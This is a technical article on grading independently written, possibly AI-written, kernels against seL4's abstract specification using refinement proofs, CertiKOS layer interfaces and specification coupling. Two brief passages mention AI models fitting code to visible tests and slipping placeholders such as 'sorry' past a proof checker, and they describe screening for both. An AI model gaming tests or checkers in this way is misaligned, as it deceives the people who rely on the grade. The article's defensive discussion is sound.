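# Grading an independently written kernel against an existing verified kernel specification

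## Kernel specifications, refinement proofs and the grading task

An operating system kernel is the software that runs in a processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to the hardware. It divides the processor's time among programs, gives each program its own memory, carries messages between programs and forwards signals from devices. The hardware does not protect the rest of the machine from the kernel, so a single kernel bug can do arbitrary damage, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) observe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

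Testing finds many kernel bugs but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification aims to do so with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's code matches a precise description of its behavior. The best known of the few kernels with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel, which stays small by running device drivers and most other services as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented the proof for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, though they assumed that the assembler and boot code were correct. The developers of CertiKOS, another verified kernel, built and proved it in layers.

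The seL4 team developed its specification and code together, and each shaped the other. AI systems now write kernels too. Could an existing specification, backed by years of proof work, serve as a fixed standard for grading a kernel that an AI system wrote from scratch?

### Specification, code and proof

A kernel manual describes in English what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does. A formal specification describes the same behavior in formal logic. It defines the kernel's state, which includes the threads (the strands of execution that share the processor), the memory, and the rights each program holds. For every operation, it then gives the states that may follow. A specification is therefore a mathematical machine with states and steps. The kernel's code is also such a machine once someone has given the programming language a mathematical meaning.

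seL4's top-level description, its abstract specification, ran to about 4,900 lines in 2009. It fixes the binary format of arguments and error reports, because programs depend on them. It models memory and the pointers into it explicitly, but otherwise it describes the kernel's data with sets, lists, trees, functions and records, and leaves the efficient data structures to lower levels. Beneath it sits the executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell and which fixes data structures close to those of the C code. One proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and a second connects the executable one to the C.

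People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks that every step of a proof follows by the rules of its logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, and the CertiKOS team used Coq, now renamed Rocq. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, relied on this when they verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, with extensive help from AI agents. They did not have to inspect the proof, which was about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, because Rocq had checked that it establishes the stated theorem. A person still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

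A proof assistant cannot check whether a specification describes a kernel that people want. Klein and colleagues conceded in 2009 that, as a cynic might say, their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argued that the abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and that its concepts are easier to reason about. The seL4 project still tests its verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

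The specification, the code and the proof are separate artefacts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines them for AI-written programs in general: the specification is the intent in a formal language, the code is an implementation that can run, and the proof demonstrates that the code meets the specification. Grading a different kernel means keeping the specification and replacing the code. The old proof cannot be reused whole, because much of it concerns the old code's functions, global variables and the shape of its linked lists. The new kernel needs a new proof of the same kind of theorem.

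### Refinement by forward simulation

The theorem is that the implementation refines the specification, which means the specification allows everything the implementation can do. *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (Cock, Klein and Sewell, 2008) gives the version used in the first stage of the seL4 proof. In this version, refinement holds if, for any starting condition and any sequence of events (system calls, page faults, timer interrupts and so on), every externally visible result the implementation can produce is one the specification can also produce.

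Event sequences have no maximum length, so nobody can check them one by one. Forward simulation reduces the problem to checking single steps. The prover first defines a state relation, which determines which implementation states represent which specification states. For example, seL4 uses capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give a program a right over a kernel object. The abstract state records which capability descends from which in a tree, and the executable specification represents that tree as a doubly linked list with some level information. The state relation must specify which lists represent which trees.

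Write `R(a, c)` for "implementation state c represents specification state a", and `I(c)` for the invariants, which are the properties that hold before and after every kernel operation. The central condition is then:

`If R(a, c) and I(c), and the implementation can step from c to c′, then the specification can step, on the same event, from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) and I(c′).`

To complete the argument, every initial state of the implementation must represent some initial state of the specification and satisfy the invariants, and related states must look the same from outside. Refinement then follows by induction. The two machines start out related and each step keeps them related, so at the end an observer of the implementation sees only what the specification could also have produced.

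Without the invariants, the step condition would be false, because most arrangements of bits in a kernel's memory are not well-formed states. For example, a linked list that loops back on itself represents no tree, and a kernel that started from one would do things that no specification allows. The prover therefore claims the step condition only for well-formed states, and must also prove that every operation leaves the state well-formed. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants for seL4, and establishing them took about 80% of the effort in the stage between the abstract and the executable specification.

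The seL4 team split the condition function by function. Cock and colleagues' predicate *corres* relates one function of the implementation to its abstract counterpart, takes the invariants as preconditions, and requires that the implementation can fail only where the specification can. The team therefore had to prove the absence of crashes only for the abstract specification.

A simpler form is available when both machines are deterministic, so that each state has exactly one successor. The state relation can then often be a function, AF, the abstraction function, which computes the specification state that an implementation state represents. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, use this form in Serval, a framework that hands the proof to an automatic solver. With RI for the invariant ("representation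 invariant"), the two obligations are:

`RI(c) ⇒ RI(f_impl(c))`

`RI(c) and AF(c) = s ⇒ AF(f_impl(c)) = f_spec(s)`

In Serval, running the code and then abstracting the resulting state must give the same result as abstracting the initial state and then running the specification. The specification and code move in lock-step, and the proof does not have to search for a matching abstract state a′. The developer supplies the type of specification states, the function `f_spec`, the abstraction function and the invariant. If the target were an existing specification, the first two would already exist, but each kernel would need a new abstraction function and invariant.

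### Three threads and two schedulers

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. Suppose threads 1, 2 and 3 become runnable in that order, and a thread leaves the waiting collection when the kernel picks it. A first-in-first-out kernel would first run thread 1, which has waited longest, while a last-in-first-out kernel would first run thread 3, the newest. One specification might represent the runnable threads in its state as a set and let the scheduler pick any member. Another might represent them as an ordered queue, where new threads join at the back and the scheduler takes the thread at the front.

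| Event | First-in-first-out kernel | Last-in-first-out kernel | Set specification | Queue specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 arrive | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | {1, 2, 3} | [1, 2, 3] |
| Processor falls free | runs 1, leaves [2, 3] | runs 3, leaves [1, 2] | runs any one, leaves the other two | runs 1, leaves [2, 3] |

For the set specification, the state relation maps each list to the set of its members. When the first kernel runs thread 1, the specification allows that choice, and the remaining list [2, 3] represents the remaining set {2, 3}. When the second kernel runs thread 3, the specification allows that too, and [1, 2] represents {1, 2}. Both kernels therefore refine the specification. The only invariant they need is that the list holds each runnable thread exactly once and nothing else.

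The first kernel passes against the queue specification, with a relation that equates the two lists. The second kernel fails under every relation. After threads 1, 2 and 3 arrive, it runs 3, and a successful simulation would imply that the specification allows this, but the specification can only run 1. For example, a relation could read the kernel's list backwards, so that [1, 2, 3] represents the queue [3, 2, 1]. The pick then matches, but the relation fails if thread 4 arrives before the pick. The specification puts 4 at the back and gets [3, 2, 1, 4], while the kernel's list, read backwards, is [4, 3, 2, 1].

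Last-in-first-out order is acceptable, at least if nobody promised fairness. The second kernel fails because the queue specification contains a decision that belonged to one implementation. Coupling is the degree to which a specification contains such decisions. seL4's 2009 abstract specification left the choice of thread open, much as the set specification does.

Some coupling is less harmful than this. Nelson and colleagues' worked example for Serval is a six-instruction program that replaces the number in register a0 with its sign (1, 0 or −1), using a second register, a1, as scratch space. Their detailed specification also records the final value of a1, which is 1 if the input was negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose another programmer writes a version that tests for positive numbers first. On input 5, the new program leaves a 1 in a1 where the specification has a 0, so the lock-step equation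 fails under the original abstraction function, which copies both registers.

It holds again under a different function, which copies a0 and, instead of reading a1, computes the specification's second value as 1 if a0 is negative and 0 otherwise. A number is negative exactly when its sign is negative, so the two sides agree for every input. The new program passes as long as nothing outside it reads a1. If a1 counts as visible output, this function is not legitimate and the program should fail.

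A visible implementation choice in the specification therefore excludes other kernels outright. A hidden one may let them in, at the price of extra proof work to reconstruct data that the new kernel never stores. (Nelson and colleagues note that the specification's author can also avoid the problem by marking the scratch register "don't care".)

Forward simulation can fail even when a kernel behaves as its specification allows, for reasons unrelated to coupling in what an observer can see. For example, a specification may choose the next thread to run at the moment of arrival, while the kernel chooses only when the processor becomes free. An observer can't tell the two apart, since any thread may turn out to run, but the step condition fails because the specification's choice comes before the kernel's. The lack of a forward simulation is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is wrong. The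 standard remedy is a backward simulation, which matches steps starting from the later state. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) covers both methods and their combinations.

### What the grader fixes and what the candidate brings

Call the independently written kernel the candidate. The grading task is to establish, with a proof that a proof assistant accepts, that the candidate refines a specification that was complete before the candidate existed. The parts divide like this:

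| Part | Who supplies it | Kept or new |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Grader | Kept, unchanged |
| Definition of what is visible from outside | Grader | Kept |
| Formal model of the programming language, the hardware and user programs | Grader | Kept if the candidate uses the same language and processor |
| Code | Candidate's author | New |
| State relation and invariants on the code | Whoever writes the proof | New |
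| Proof | Candidate's author or anyone else, human or machine | New |

Grading differs from ordinary verification because the specification cannot change. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, roughly half to correct bugs and the rest to make verification easier. When the proof for a candidate kernel gets stuck, only the code, the relation, the invariants and the proof itself can change.

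The grader can let the other side choose the state relation only because the other side cannot define what is visible. A relation that holds between every specification state and every implementation state satisfies the step condition for practically any kernel, since any specification step counts as a match for whatever the kernel does. The requirement that related states look the same from outside excludes this relation. In the 2008 version of the seL4 proof, the visible part was the machine state, such as registers, which the abstract and executable models share.

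The formal model of the programming language is a less obvious constraint. A theorem about C code is a theorem about that code's translation into the proof assistant, and in 2009 the seL4 translation covered a large subset of C that excluded goto statements, calls through function pointers and the addresses of local variables. A candidate kernel that uses any of these features, or is written in Rust, needs a different translation before anyone can state the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this issue by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, on a model of the RISC-V processor. User programs are easier to handle because the seL4 proof assumes they can change anything they have access to, in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

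The checker accepts a submission when the file contains a complete proof of exactly the agreed theorem. Proof languages have placeholders that let an unfinished proof through, such as *sorry* in the proof assistant Lean, so the grader has to screen for them. Bursuc and colleagues used the same arrangement on a small scale. They gave a language model a specification, let it write the code and proof, screened the output for known ways of bypassing the check, and then ran the checker. Most of their tasks require a single function. A kernel has hundreds, with invariants that span all of them, but the rule for accepting a submission would be the same.

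A pass is a definite result, but its value depends on the theorem proved and the assumptions behind it. Failure to find a proof is much less conclusive, because the candidate may be wrong or the prover may have stopped too early.

People now check machine-written code mostly with tests. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that produced a complete, bootable operating system. The checks were compilation, execution and a review against a written plan, and the result passes its functional test suite. But a test suite only samples behaviour, and a model that can see the tests can write code to fit them. Bursuc and colleagues withheld their unit tests from the models for this reason. A specification can safely be public because it covers every input, and code that satisfies it on all of them is correct by its standard.

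Another option is to let a model write the specification as well. *BODHI* (2026) reports a success rate of 96.73%, up from an earlier best of 55.10%, on a benchmark of 245 tasks that ask for formal specifications of system calls from the research kernel Hyperkernel, given their C code. This is useful for documenting a kernel that people already trust, but it doesn't suit grading, because a specification that faithfully describes buggy code includes the bug, and the proof still succeeds. A specification written before the candidate kernel avoids this problem because it isn't derived from the candidate's code.

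A fixed specification also saves reading, because one careful study of it serves for every later candidate. seL4's specification has had more scrutiny than a single study. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in its verified code since the 2009 proof, over more than 15 years of testing and deployment. Refinement also carries over to a passing candidate's code many of the properties that others have already proved of the specification.

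A fixed specification fits only one kind of kernel. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that all implementations that refine seL4's abstract specification will be binary compatible, meaning the same compiled programs run on each of them. A candidate kernel must therefore provide seL4's system calls, with the same encodings and error reports. A Unix-like kernel such as xv6 cannot pass, however good it is, and an AI system must know the specification before it starts writing a kernel to be graded against it.

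## Reading seL4's abstract specification

seL4's abstract specification is a directory of Isabelle files in L4.verified, the repository that holds the kernel's formal specifications and proofs. The files mostly follow the kernel's subsystems, with one for messages between threads, one for scheduling, one for the creation of objects, and so on. In 2012 Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, put the total at about 5,500 lines.

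The specification resembles a program, except that a step may choose any member of a set. Each function takes the kernel's state and performs a sequence of reads, checks, updates and such choices. Formally, a function maps a state to a set of possible outcomes, each consisting of a return value and a new state. A grader has to work out which of these definitions a kernel by another author could satisfy.

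### The kernel's state

One of the files, General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Abstract Specification Instantiations* (2014), lists the fields of the state as they stood before a refactoring in May 2025. (General Dynamics C4 Systems held the copyright.)

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `kheap` | The kernel heap, a partial function from addresses to kernel objects |
| `cdt` | The capability derivation tree, a partial function from each capability's location to its parent's location |
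| `is_original_cap` | Which capabilities count as originals |
| `cur_thread`, `idle_thread` | The running thread, and the thread that runs when there is nothing to do |
| `machine_state` | A model of the hardware, including the contents of memory |
| `interrupt_irq_node`, `interrupt_states` | Bookkeeping for each hardware interrupt |
| `arch_state` | Data that exist only on one type of processor |
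| `exst` | A slot for extra detail, which one version of the specification fills and another leaves empty |

The heap holds the kernel objects. According to General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Basic Data Structures* (2014), user programs can request objects including threads, endpoints (where threads meet to exchange messages), notifications (which carry signals), capability tables, and processor-specific objects such as page tables. Daum, Billing and Klein, in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*, describe how the heap differs between levels. On the 32-bit ARM processor they studied, a page table has 256 entries. The C code and the executable specification represent each entry as a separate item in the heap, while the abstract specification represents the whole table as a single object at its starting address. That object is a function from an 8-bit index to entries. A candidate kernel can group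 its data in either of these ways or another, as long as someone can define the corresponding function.

The slot `exst` exists because the specification has two versions. In the deterministic version, the slot holds nine fields. Seven concern scheduling, including each thread's priority and time slice, a timetable of domains (groups of threads that get the processor for a fixed period), and the ready queues, which have one list of threads for each pair of domain and priority. The other two are a count of work done and the order of siblings in the derivation tree. In the nondeterministic version, the slot is empty. Where the missing data would have determined an outcome, the specification allows any of the alternatives. We can call this version "loose".

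### Receiving a message

Suppose thread X is waiting to send a message on an endpoint, and thread Y now asks to receive one there. Sewell (2025), in *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, works through this case. Y's request makes the processor enter the kernel, and a single function describes everything that happens until the kernel hands the processor back. Without its error handler, it reads:

```
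call_kernel event:
    handle_event event
    schedule
    activate_thread
```

For this event, `handle_event` calls the function for receiving. In Sewell's simplified account, this function walks through Y's capability tables to find the capability that Y named. It then checks that the capability refers to an endpoint or a notification and includes the right to receive. If no sender were waiting, it would mark Y as blocked. Since X is waiting, it transfers the message, which completes both X's request and Y's.

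The transfer copies data between the two threads' registers and message buffers. If the message also carries capabilities, the transfer updates capability tables, the derivation tree, the record of originals and, in the deterministic version, the order of siblings. One message can therefore change five of the fields in the table above. Next, `schedule` picks a thread to run, not necessarily Y, and `activate_thread` prepares it.

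A candidate kernel does not need functions with these names or boundaries, because the refinement theorem compares states only before and after the whole kernel entry. It could look for a waiting sender before it checks Y's rights, as long as it ends in a state the specification allows. But the candidate does need to hold enough information to recover the abstract state. This is easy for most fields but takes more thought for the derivation tree.

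### The derivation tree in three forms

A kernel must not reuse a block of memory while a program still holds a capability to whatever was there before. As Klein and colleagues explain, seL4 uses the derivation tree to find and invalidate such capabilities. A program can also revoke a capability, which deletes all its descendants in the tree.

For example, suppose a program holds a capability U to untyped memory, which is memory that nobody has yet turned into objects. It creates object B from this memory and then object A. It then copies its capability to A, and the kernel records the copy, C, as a child of A. The specifications and the code represent the result as follows:

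| Level | Representation |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification, both versions | A → U, B → U, C → A (each capability points to its parent) |
| Abstract specification, deterministic version only | U: [A, B], A: [C] (each capability has an ordered list of children) |
| Executable specification and C code | U ↔ A ↔ C ↔ B (a doubly linked list) |

A comes before B because the deterministic version puts new children at the front. The linked list is in prefix order, so each capability's descendants follow it directly, before its next sibling.

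The parent function does not record the order of siblings. The list U, B, A, C would also represent it, so a kernel that adds new children at the back satisfies the loose version. The deterministic version requires one order. It also contains a function, `next_slot`, which computes each capability's successor in the linked list: the first child if there is one, otherwise the next sibling, otherwise the next sibling of the nearest ancestor that has one. For C, it goes up to A and returns A's next sibling, B. According to a comment in the file, `next_slot` replicates a function of the Haskell specification. The deterministic version is therefore coupled to the implementation, because it models how the implementation traverses its data.

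When a program revokes U, the kernel may delete the three descendants in any order under the loose version. The deterministic version always deletes the first child, and the children of a deleted capability take its place in the list, so the order is A, C, B. The difference is visible only if the revocation stops partway. A capability can have thousands of descendants, so seL4's code contains preemption points, where a long operation may stop to let the kernel handle an interrupt. If the revocation stops after one deletion, a program that runs next can find A's original capability gone and B's still usable. A candidate that deletes B first satisfies the loose version but fails the deterministic one.

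A candidate could replace the linked list with other structures. The simplest is a parent pointer in each entry of a capability table. This gives the parent function directly, but the kernel must search all capabilities to find the descendants of one. Pointers to the first child and next sibling would make revocation faster. A separate hash table from locations to parents would also work, as would an array in which each entry records its depth. The parent function that each structure represents can be defined in a few lines, but the invariants would take much longer to prove.

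Memory is the main limit on these alternatives. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that seL4 allocates every kernel data structure either at boot or as an object that a user program creates from untyped memory. Programs can observe the size of a capability table because it determines how many tables fit into a region. One more pointer per capability would double the size of seL4's capabilities, so a candidate with parent pointers would have tables of the wrong size. It would have to fit its tree into the space seL4 uses, or reserve a separate area at boot large enough for the worst case. The abstract specification prescribes the sizes that seL4's linked list needed, although the list itself does not appear in the specification.

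The compact list can also represent only a limited depth of derivation, which is the main reason seL4 refuses to copy certain capabilities. A candidate that stored a full tree could allow these copies, but it would report success where the specification requires an error.

### What is open, required and inherited

The table sorts the specification's main contents by how much freedom they leave. "Required" means that any kernel running seL4's programs would need the feature, and "inherited" means that the feature comes from how the seL4 team built its first kernel.

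| Content | Status | What a candidate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the next thread | Open in the loose version | Use any rule that picks a runnable thread |
| Order of deletion during revocation | Open in the loose version | Use any order |
| Choice among free address-space identifiers | Open in the loose version | Pick any free one |
| Data structures inside the kernel | Open | Use any that fit the prescribed object sizes |
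| Call numbers, argument formats, error codes | Required | Match them exactly |
| Sizes of kernel objects | Required | Match them exactly |
| Order of checks on a faulty request | Inherited | Copy it where the error code reveals it |
| Existence of address-space identifiers | Inherited | Copy them, since programs handle them |
| Preemption points | Inherited | Stop only where the specification allows it |
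| Memory addresses as names of objects | Inherited | Use other names internally, with a translation |
| Processor-specific definitions | Partly inherited, partly dictated by hardware | Use the set for its own processor |

Matichuk and Murray counted only three main places where the specification used nondeterminism to hide implementation details, which are listed in the first three rows of the table. The specification's other open choices come from describing data abstractly.

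The required part is larger than one would expect from the number of system calls. seL4 had six in 2014, five of which need a capability, but programs use them to invoke operations on kernel objects. Klein and colleagues therefore describe the effective interface as the sum of the interfaces of all object types. The seL4 reference manual also has a section on error codes, because programs act on them. The interface is still growing. In July 2025 the project added a new kind of capability to the three ARM variants of the specification.

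A compatible kernel must do some things that the abstract specification does not cover, such as setting up the environment in which the first thread starts. The manual has a chapter on this environment, which includes a page of boot information. According to its README, the specification contains only a dummy initial state, meant to show that some state satisfies the invariants. A file meant to describe real initialization is on hold. A candidate could therefore pass against the specification and still be unable to start any seL4 program.

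The order of checks is the least obvious of the inherited features. Suppose a program makes a request with two faulty arguments. A specification written as a sequence of steps returns the error for whichever check comes first. A programmer working from a manual that lists both errors might check the arguments in the other order. The resulting kernel would still reject the request and protect the system equally well, but it would fail the grading because it returns a different error code. An AI system that has read the specification can easily copy the order, so in practice requiring the same order mostly penalizes kernels written without knowledge of the specification.

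Address-space identifiers, the numbers seL4 gives to address spaces, are a clearer case of a requirement nobody would choose. Klein and colleagues described them in 2014 as a visible artefact of the implementation at the time, "not fundamental in any way", and expected to remove them. Later versions of the specification still had them, and a new kernel has to provide them because programs can see them.

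The specification gives a candidate more freedom at preemption points. In the loose version, the kernel may stop or continue at each point, so a candidate that finishes every revocation without stopping is acceptable, although it will respond slowly to interrupts. A candidate may not add preemption points that expose states the specification never reaches. The deterministic version is stricter because it counts units of work and compares the count with a limit of 100. That number is arbitrary, but a kernel that used 200 would handle some interrupts at different times.

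The processor-specific definitions reflect the project's history. According to the slides *Adapting to demand seL4 proofs and proof engineering practice*, the original scope was one 32-bit ARM architecture on one platform, with one core. The team put virtual memory in the processor-specific part and treated threads and messages as generic. The main file of data types, by General Dynamics C4 Systems, takes page-table objects, memory access rights and the number of bits in a badge (a number that tells a receiver which capability the sender used), among other things, from the processor-specific part. The directory now has five variants: 32-bit ARM with and without virtualization, 64-bit ARM, RISC-V and 64-bit x86. A candidate kernel for any other processor can't be graded against the specification until someone writes a variant for that processor.

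Some processor-specific detail isn't coupling. For example, the hardware reads page tables, so every kernel for the same processor must store them in the same format.

### Object names and what the theorem compares

The abstract specification identifies a kernel object by its memory address, and Daum and colleagues note that this address is the same at all three levels, down to the C code. A candidate kernel might instead number its threads, or place them elsewhere in the memory the program supplied. Whether either difference counts as a failure depends on what the theorem compares.

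The original seL4 theorem compared only the parts of the state that programs see directly, such as registers and the contents of user memory. Daum and colleagues strengthened it to compare the whole abstract state. To do this, they defined abstraction functions for the executable specification and the C code. Proofcraft, a company that works on the seL4 proofs, takes the same approach for 64-bit ARM in its file *Abstract datatype for the executable specification* (2023).

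In this work, Daum and colleagues also removed needless detail from two places in the specification, so a candidate's author now has fewer meaningless distinctions to reproduce. The abstract state used to keep information about deleted objects that the lower levels did not have, so no function could have recovered it. It also had several ways to write the same memory permission.

An author who grades a candidate against the stronger theorem must supply a function from the candidate's states to abstract states. The grader fixes the part that reads program-visible state, such as registers and user memory, and the author writes the rest. For a thread object, the function may translate the candidate's own number into the address seL4 would have used, if the candidate's state contains enough information to work it out. The author has less freedom with a page of user memory, because devices read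 and write physical memory directly and their drivers need the true address.

### Why the specification became more deterministic

The loose version accepts more kernels, including some bad ones, which makes it an appealing but weaker target. Its scheduler may run any runnable thread or the idle thread, so a kernel that always ran the idle thread would pass. Before 2025 the loose version did not record priorities, and a kernel that ignored them would pass as well.

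The seL4 team made the specification more deterministic for a different reason, which was confidentiality. A kernel provides confidentiality if one program's secrets cannot reach another program without permission. To prove this, one compares two runs that differ only in the secret and shows that the other program sees the same in both. Now suppose that threads 1 and 2 are runnable, a third thread holds a secret bit, and the kernel uses this bit to decide which thread to run:

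`Specification: bit = 0 allows {run 1, run 2}; bit = 1 allows {run 1, run 2}`

`Kernel: bit = 0 gives run 1; bit = 1 gives run 2`

If a kernel uses a secret bit to choose which thread to run, and always makes a choice the specification allows, it refines the specification but reveals the bit to anyone who can see which thread runs. The specification looks secure because it allows the same set of outcomes for both values of the bit, and the leak appears only when an implementation uses the bit to pick from that set.

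Refinement preserves integrity, which means that a program cannot change what it has no right to change, because integrity is a claim about each run on its own. If every step that the specification allows respects integrity, so does every step of any kernel that refines the specification. Refinement may not preserve confidentiality, which is a claim about pairs of runs, because the kernel can choose differently in each run. Matichuk and Murray therefore needed a specification that defined exactly how the kernel schedules threads, picks identifiers and orders deletions.

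A separate deterministic specification would have duplicated about 98% of the existing one, and the team would have had to prove that the two were related and keep both up to date. Matichuk and Murray wrote what they call an extensible specification instead. Their example is a function that hands out a free ID. The state contains the set `ids` of free IDs and a field `more`, whose type is left for later:

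```
alloc:
    S = select_ext(ids, more)
    if S is empty or not a subset of ids: S = ids
    choose any i in S
    ids = ids − {i}
    more = update_ext(i, more)
    return i
```

In the loose version, `more` holds nothing useful and `select_ext` returns the whole set `ids`, so `alloc` may return any free ID. If `more` contains a list of the free IDs and `select_ext` returns only the first element, `alloc` is deterministic. This requires an invariant that the list contains exactly the members of `ids`, each once. The line that checks `S` guarantees that the result is a free ID whatever `select_ext` does. A single proof that `alloc` returns an ID that was free before the call and is not free after it therefore covers every version.

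For seL4 itself, Matichuk and Murray changed about 2% of the specification and about 1,000 of the roughly 65,000 lines of existing proofs about it. They had not yet included the scheduler, because a design that preserves confidentiality was still in progress. The file from General Dynamics C4 Systems shows the later result, with the scheduler's queues and timetable in the extension slot.

Using the same mechanism to plug in a candidate's own scheduler as a third version would require changes to the specification, so the grader would no longer have a fixed target. The technique allows a third version in principle, but the interface for extensions in seL4's files refers to the data types of seL4's deterministic version. According to a comment in the files, the interface permits only two sensible instances in practice.

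On 1 May 2025, a commit to L4.verified titled "refactor det_ext to remove scheduler state" changed at least nine of the specification's files, including those that define the kernel's objects and its scheduler. `det_ext` is the record that fills the extension slot. The title and the list of files suggest that the queues, priorities and timetable moved into the state that both versions share, leaving the work count and the sibling order in the slot. If so, even the loose version now prescribes seL4's scheduler, and a last-in-first-out kernel would fail against both versions, as would the kernel that only ever idles.

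The README still describes the specification as an extensible family, so the technique itself remains. Sewell's slides from September 2025 still list part of the scheduler's state as extended state, perhaps because his work builds on the older layout. A grader who wants the specification to leave the choice of thread open should read the scheduling file in the exact version being used, or use a version from before May 2025.

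### One kernel entry, one step

The function `call_kernel` maps the state at entry to the state at exit. Sewell points out that this matches seL4's unusual design. Each time the processor enters the kernel, a short piece of assembly code calls a C function that runs to completion, so no C call is left unfinished while a user program runs.

Daum and colleagues describe the model around this function, in which the machine is always in user, kernel or idle mode. In user mode, the current program computes or triggers an event such as a system call. In idle mode, only a device interrupt can occur. Either kind of event moves the machine to kernel mode, where a single kernel transition handles the event and returns the machine to user or idle mode. When a revocation stops at a preemption point, the kernel transition ends early.

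A kernel that runs on several processor cores does not fit this model. While one core is in the kernel, another can run a user program that changes the message buffer the kernel is reading. The model has one mode and one current thread, so it cannot represent this. A lock that admits one core at a time to the kernel would stop kernel operations from overlapping, but user programs on other cores would still run during them. In 2014 Klein and colleagues mentioned an experimental multicore version of seL4, with a formal argument that carries large parts of the proof over to it. A multicore candidate would need a similar argument, or the grader could grade only its single-core configuration.

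Interrupts cause a similar difficulty on one core. Klein and colleagues (2009) consider kernel code of the form A; X; B, where A prepares what X needs and X prepares what B needs. If the kernel can switch to other work at X, A must leave the state ready for anything that might run in between, and all of that work must leave it ready for B. seL4 mostly avoids the problem by keeping interrupts disabled in the kernel, except at limited preemption points.

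An interruptible candidate may still be provable against the specification. If the work done during an interrupt touches only data that the interrupted operation does not use, the result is the same as if the two had run one after the other, so the proof can rearrange them into two separate kernel entries. Sewell gives a small example in which his project proved that a message transfer and a change to a thread's running state can happen in either order, because they use different parts of the abstract state. But a candidate's author would have to prove facts like this for every pair of operations that can overlap, and the proof may fail where two operations share data.

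Many kernels also give each thread its own kernel stack, and a thread waiting for a message sleeps in the middle of a system call. seL4 has a single kernel stack and records only that the thread is blocked. A candidate with separate stacks could still pass on one core if its state relation maps each sleeping call to the matching blocked thread. The invariants would have to describe every place where a call can sleep and what remains on the stack there.

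Sewell's own complaint about atomic steps comes from people who verify user programs. When X sends a message to a waiting Y, the single step that handles X's request also writes to Y's registers and completes Y's request, so it is awkward to reason about Y alone. He proposes to split `call_kernel` into smaller steps, such as fetching the message from X and saving it to Y. A combined reply-and-receive call can take more than ten steps. The steps chained together should yield the original specification, so that the existing refinement proof still applies. In September 2025 he listed this result as "proven and then broken again", and had mostly finished showing that the states between steps satisfy the kernel's invariants. A finished version might also suit kernels that can pause between such steps, but Sewell chose the order of the steps partly to match the existing specification, and another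 kernel may pause at different points.

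## Reading CertiKOS's layer interfaces

The seL4 team wrote one large specification for a whole kernel. The developers of CertiKOS, most of them at Yale University, instead divided their kernel into thin layers and specified each one, so a grader can choose among dozens of possible targets. CertiKOS is really a family of kernels. In 2015 Gu, Koenig and colleagues, in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, described four variants for 32-bit x86 processors. The most realistic one can boot Linux as a guest and has 37 layers, which fall into six groups:

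| Group, from the bottom up | Layers | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical memory | 4 | A table of free pages and an allocator |
| Virtual memory | 7 | Page tables |
| Threads | 10 | Saved registers, thread queues, the scheduler |
| Processes | 4 | User processes and messages between them |
| Virtualization | 9 | Support for guest operating systems |
| Traps | 3 | Page faults and system calls |

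CertiKOS implements its 37 layers in about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, or roughly 80 lines per layer. The bottom interface describes x86 hardware, so a candidate kernel for another processor would need a different bottom interface, as a later port of CertiKOS to RISC-V did.

### How one layer implements the next

A layer interface has two parts, an abstract state and a set of operations. The abstract state is a mathematical description of the data the layer manages. The operations are the only way to use or change that data, and each has a specification that gives its result and the new abstract state.

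A module is the code that provides these operations. It may call the operations of the interface below, but it can't see how the code below implements them. Gu and colleagues write the claim that a module is correct as follows:

`L1 ⊢R M : L2`

This means that module M, running on top of interface L1, implements interface L2, with R as the state relation. A certified abstraction layer consists of L1, M and L2 together with a machine-checked proof of this claim. For each operation f of L2, the proof must establish this condition:

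`If R(a, m), and f takes a to a′ in L2, then M's code for f, running on L1, takes m to some m′ such that R(a′, m′).`

In this condition, a is an abstract state of L2, and m is a state of the machine below, which includes both ordinary memory and the abstract state of L1.

The condition runs in the opposite direction from forward simulation in the seL4 proof. For each step of the specification, it requires a matching execution of the code. This would normally be too weak. If the code for taking a thread off a queue sometimes returned the right thread and sometimes a random one, the condition would still hold because a correct execution would exist.

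CertiKOS avoids this problem because its machine model is deterministic. A given state and given outside inputs allow only one execution of the whole machine, so if a matching execution exists, it is the one that happens. *CompCertX* (slides by Ramananandro, Gu and colleagues, 2015) presents this reversal as a separate step of the argument. The developers preferred the specification-to-code direction because they found it easier to prove.

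Layers combine vertically. If M implements L2 on top of L1, and N implements L3 on top of L2, the two modules linked together implement L3 on top of L1:

`L1 ⊢R M : L2  and  L2 ⊢S N : L3  give  L1 ⊢R∘S M ⊕ N : L3`

The sign ⊕ stands for linking, and R∘S is the composition of the two state relations. Two modules built on the same interface can also be combined if they use the same state relation. A chain of such steps connects the hardware to the system calls.

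### Deep specifications

The proofs about single operations lead to a theorem about whole programs, called contextual refinement:

`For every program P, P ⊕ M running on L1 refines P running on L2.`

The context P can be any assembly code, including higher kernel layers and user programs. If P never gets stuck on L2, then P linked with M never gets stuck on L1, and everything it does on L1 is something P could do on L2. The theorem also covers termination, so a program that finishes on L2 can't hang because of M.

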